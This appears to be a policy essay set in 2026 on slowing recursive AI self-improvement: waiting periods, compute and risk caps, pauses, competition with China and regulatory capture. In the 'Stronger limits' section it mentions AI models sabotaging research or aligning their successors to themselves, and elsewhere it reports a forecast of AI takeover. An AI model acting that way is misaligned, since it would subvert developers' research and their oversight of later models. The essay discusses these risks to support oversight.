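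Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. If a new model would double the speed of research, 60 days with the old one achieve as much as 30 with the new one, so the company loses 30 days. If the new model would add only 10 per cent, the company loses about five and a half days. Over six generations, the losses total 180 days in the first case and about 33 in the second.

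A wait therefore slows a fast takeoff much more than a slow one. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will speed up research much should expect the rule to slow progress only slightly, so they may accept it more easily.

These estimates depend on the model's assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a version in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising test result has real value. This change alone moved the forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. The forecasts are therefore more useful for comparing delays than for predicting dates. They support the claim that a 14-day wait has more effect than a single six-week training delay, but they don't support a precise estimate in days for either.

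These waits are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

### Stronger limits

Soon after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project proposed several rules for the United States. One would let companies use an AI model in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. The public would also often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, giving society some time to react.

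Another option is to restrict how companies use their computing power. A company might have to spend 70 per cent of it on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving its models. Since companies could pass off capabilities research as safety work, they would have to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that cheated would then bear the full cost of research that its competitors could use for free. The forecasters suggest starting the safety share at about 5 per cent while auditors learn how to apply the rule.

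The forecasters also considered limiting risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1 per cent a month. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. The forecasters called such a threshold enormously high, but thought even this might be hard to meet during an intelligence explosion.

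A perfect risk limit would slow companies only when slowing down made people safer. In August, the AI Futures Project considered this the ideal rule, if governments could implement it well. By December, Lifland had come to prefer, for now, caps on computing power for AI research over limits based on judgements of risk. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can settle the kind of disagreement that filled the FAR.AI spreadsheet. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety, which also requires someone to judge whether the gains are enough.

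### The case for a pause

Lifland's group thinks that even a year or two would not be enough to work out how to align superintelligence with high confidence. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

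In 2022, Paul Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that people could learn from early failures. He now also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who co-wrote the UK AI Security Institute's warning about automated alignment, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that one company could usefully pause alone. Under the plan he defends, the company would stop its frontier training, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. He also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals.

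The commenter's figures of 80 and 60 per cent show why the option to resume matters. Suppose that the chance of a good outcome rises to 95 per cent if everyone pauses. A company that stops for good improves the odds only if the chance that others follow is above 57 per cent. If it can resume, and the pause reduces its chance of success only from 80 to 78 per cent, a 12 per cent chance that others follow is enough.

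Whether rivals would follow a company that pauses depends on which of Conitzer's games they are in. If the risks do not add up and r is 3/2, a rival does better by pausing too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival does better by carrying on, and only an enforceable agreement or a penalty would help. Public support for slowing down together, such as several AI executives gave Amodei in September, doesn't show which game the companies are in, because players in both would like everyone to wait. Amodei has pointed out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's help.

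### Would China win?

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated America's lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers learn from the outputs and algorithms of American models, so a halt would slow them down too. Theft of model weights could also erase the lead, however fast American companies worked. If American companies improved their security during a slowdown, they might end up further ahead than if they had raced and let China copy the result.

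If these estimates are right, the United States could keep its lead through a 60 to 90 day wait without an agreement with China, but not through a slowdown of many years. Amodei wants to extend the lead by tightening export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose. These controls would slow Chinese developers without restricting recursive self-improvement in American companies.

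A longer slowdown would need inspections that both countries trusted. Anthropic suggested in June that arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles could be a loose model, but Scientific American found that the suggestion lacked specifics. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas a government could hide a training run in an undeclared data centre. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to prevent large stocks of unmonitored chips from building up before there is an agreement to enforce.

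### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so many people could die during a long pause who might otherwise have been cured. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) goes further, arguing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In this view, heavy investment drives most of the recent progress, and a pause would frighten investors and be very hard to reverse.

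Katja Grace answers in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She compares the worry to someone on fire refusing to be put out for fear of never getting warm again.

The case for a pause depends heavily on whether it would end. For someone who gives equal weight to each of the next 100 years, a one-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the possible benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point. If the pause also had a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, it would have to lower that risk by about six points. The objection that a pause might become permanent applies much less to a 60-day waiting period, because investment and research continue throughout.

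### Who would gain from the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A large company can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than a small one, although he would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. A 60-day waiting period should affect the leader first, because the leader usually trains the significantly stronger model, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. Strict limits on computing power might do more to protect the leader, since a company that is behind would have less computing power to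 catch up with.

The Future of Life Institute makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic wants rules too weak to stop its own pursuit of recursive self-improvement. It cites a leaked draft bill that critics said would weaken state regulation, and says Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause unsafe development. Amodei answers part of this in his November essay. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and says complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness.

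He also believes that companies can raise one another's standards without a law, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. In Conitzer's game, this would add a reward for waiting. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. The 14-day wait will be a test of how strong the effect is, because competitors can easily copy it. Anthropic can also drop the wait at any time, whereas under Amodei's proposed law an agency would decide how long it lasts.
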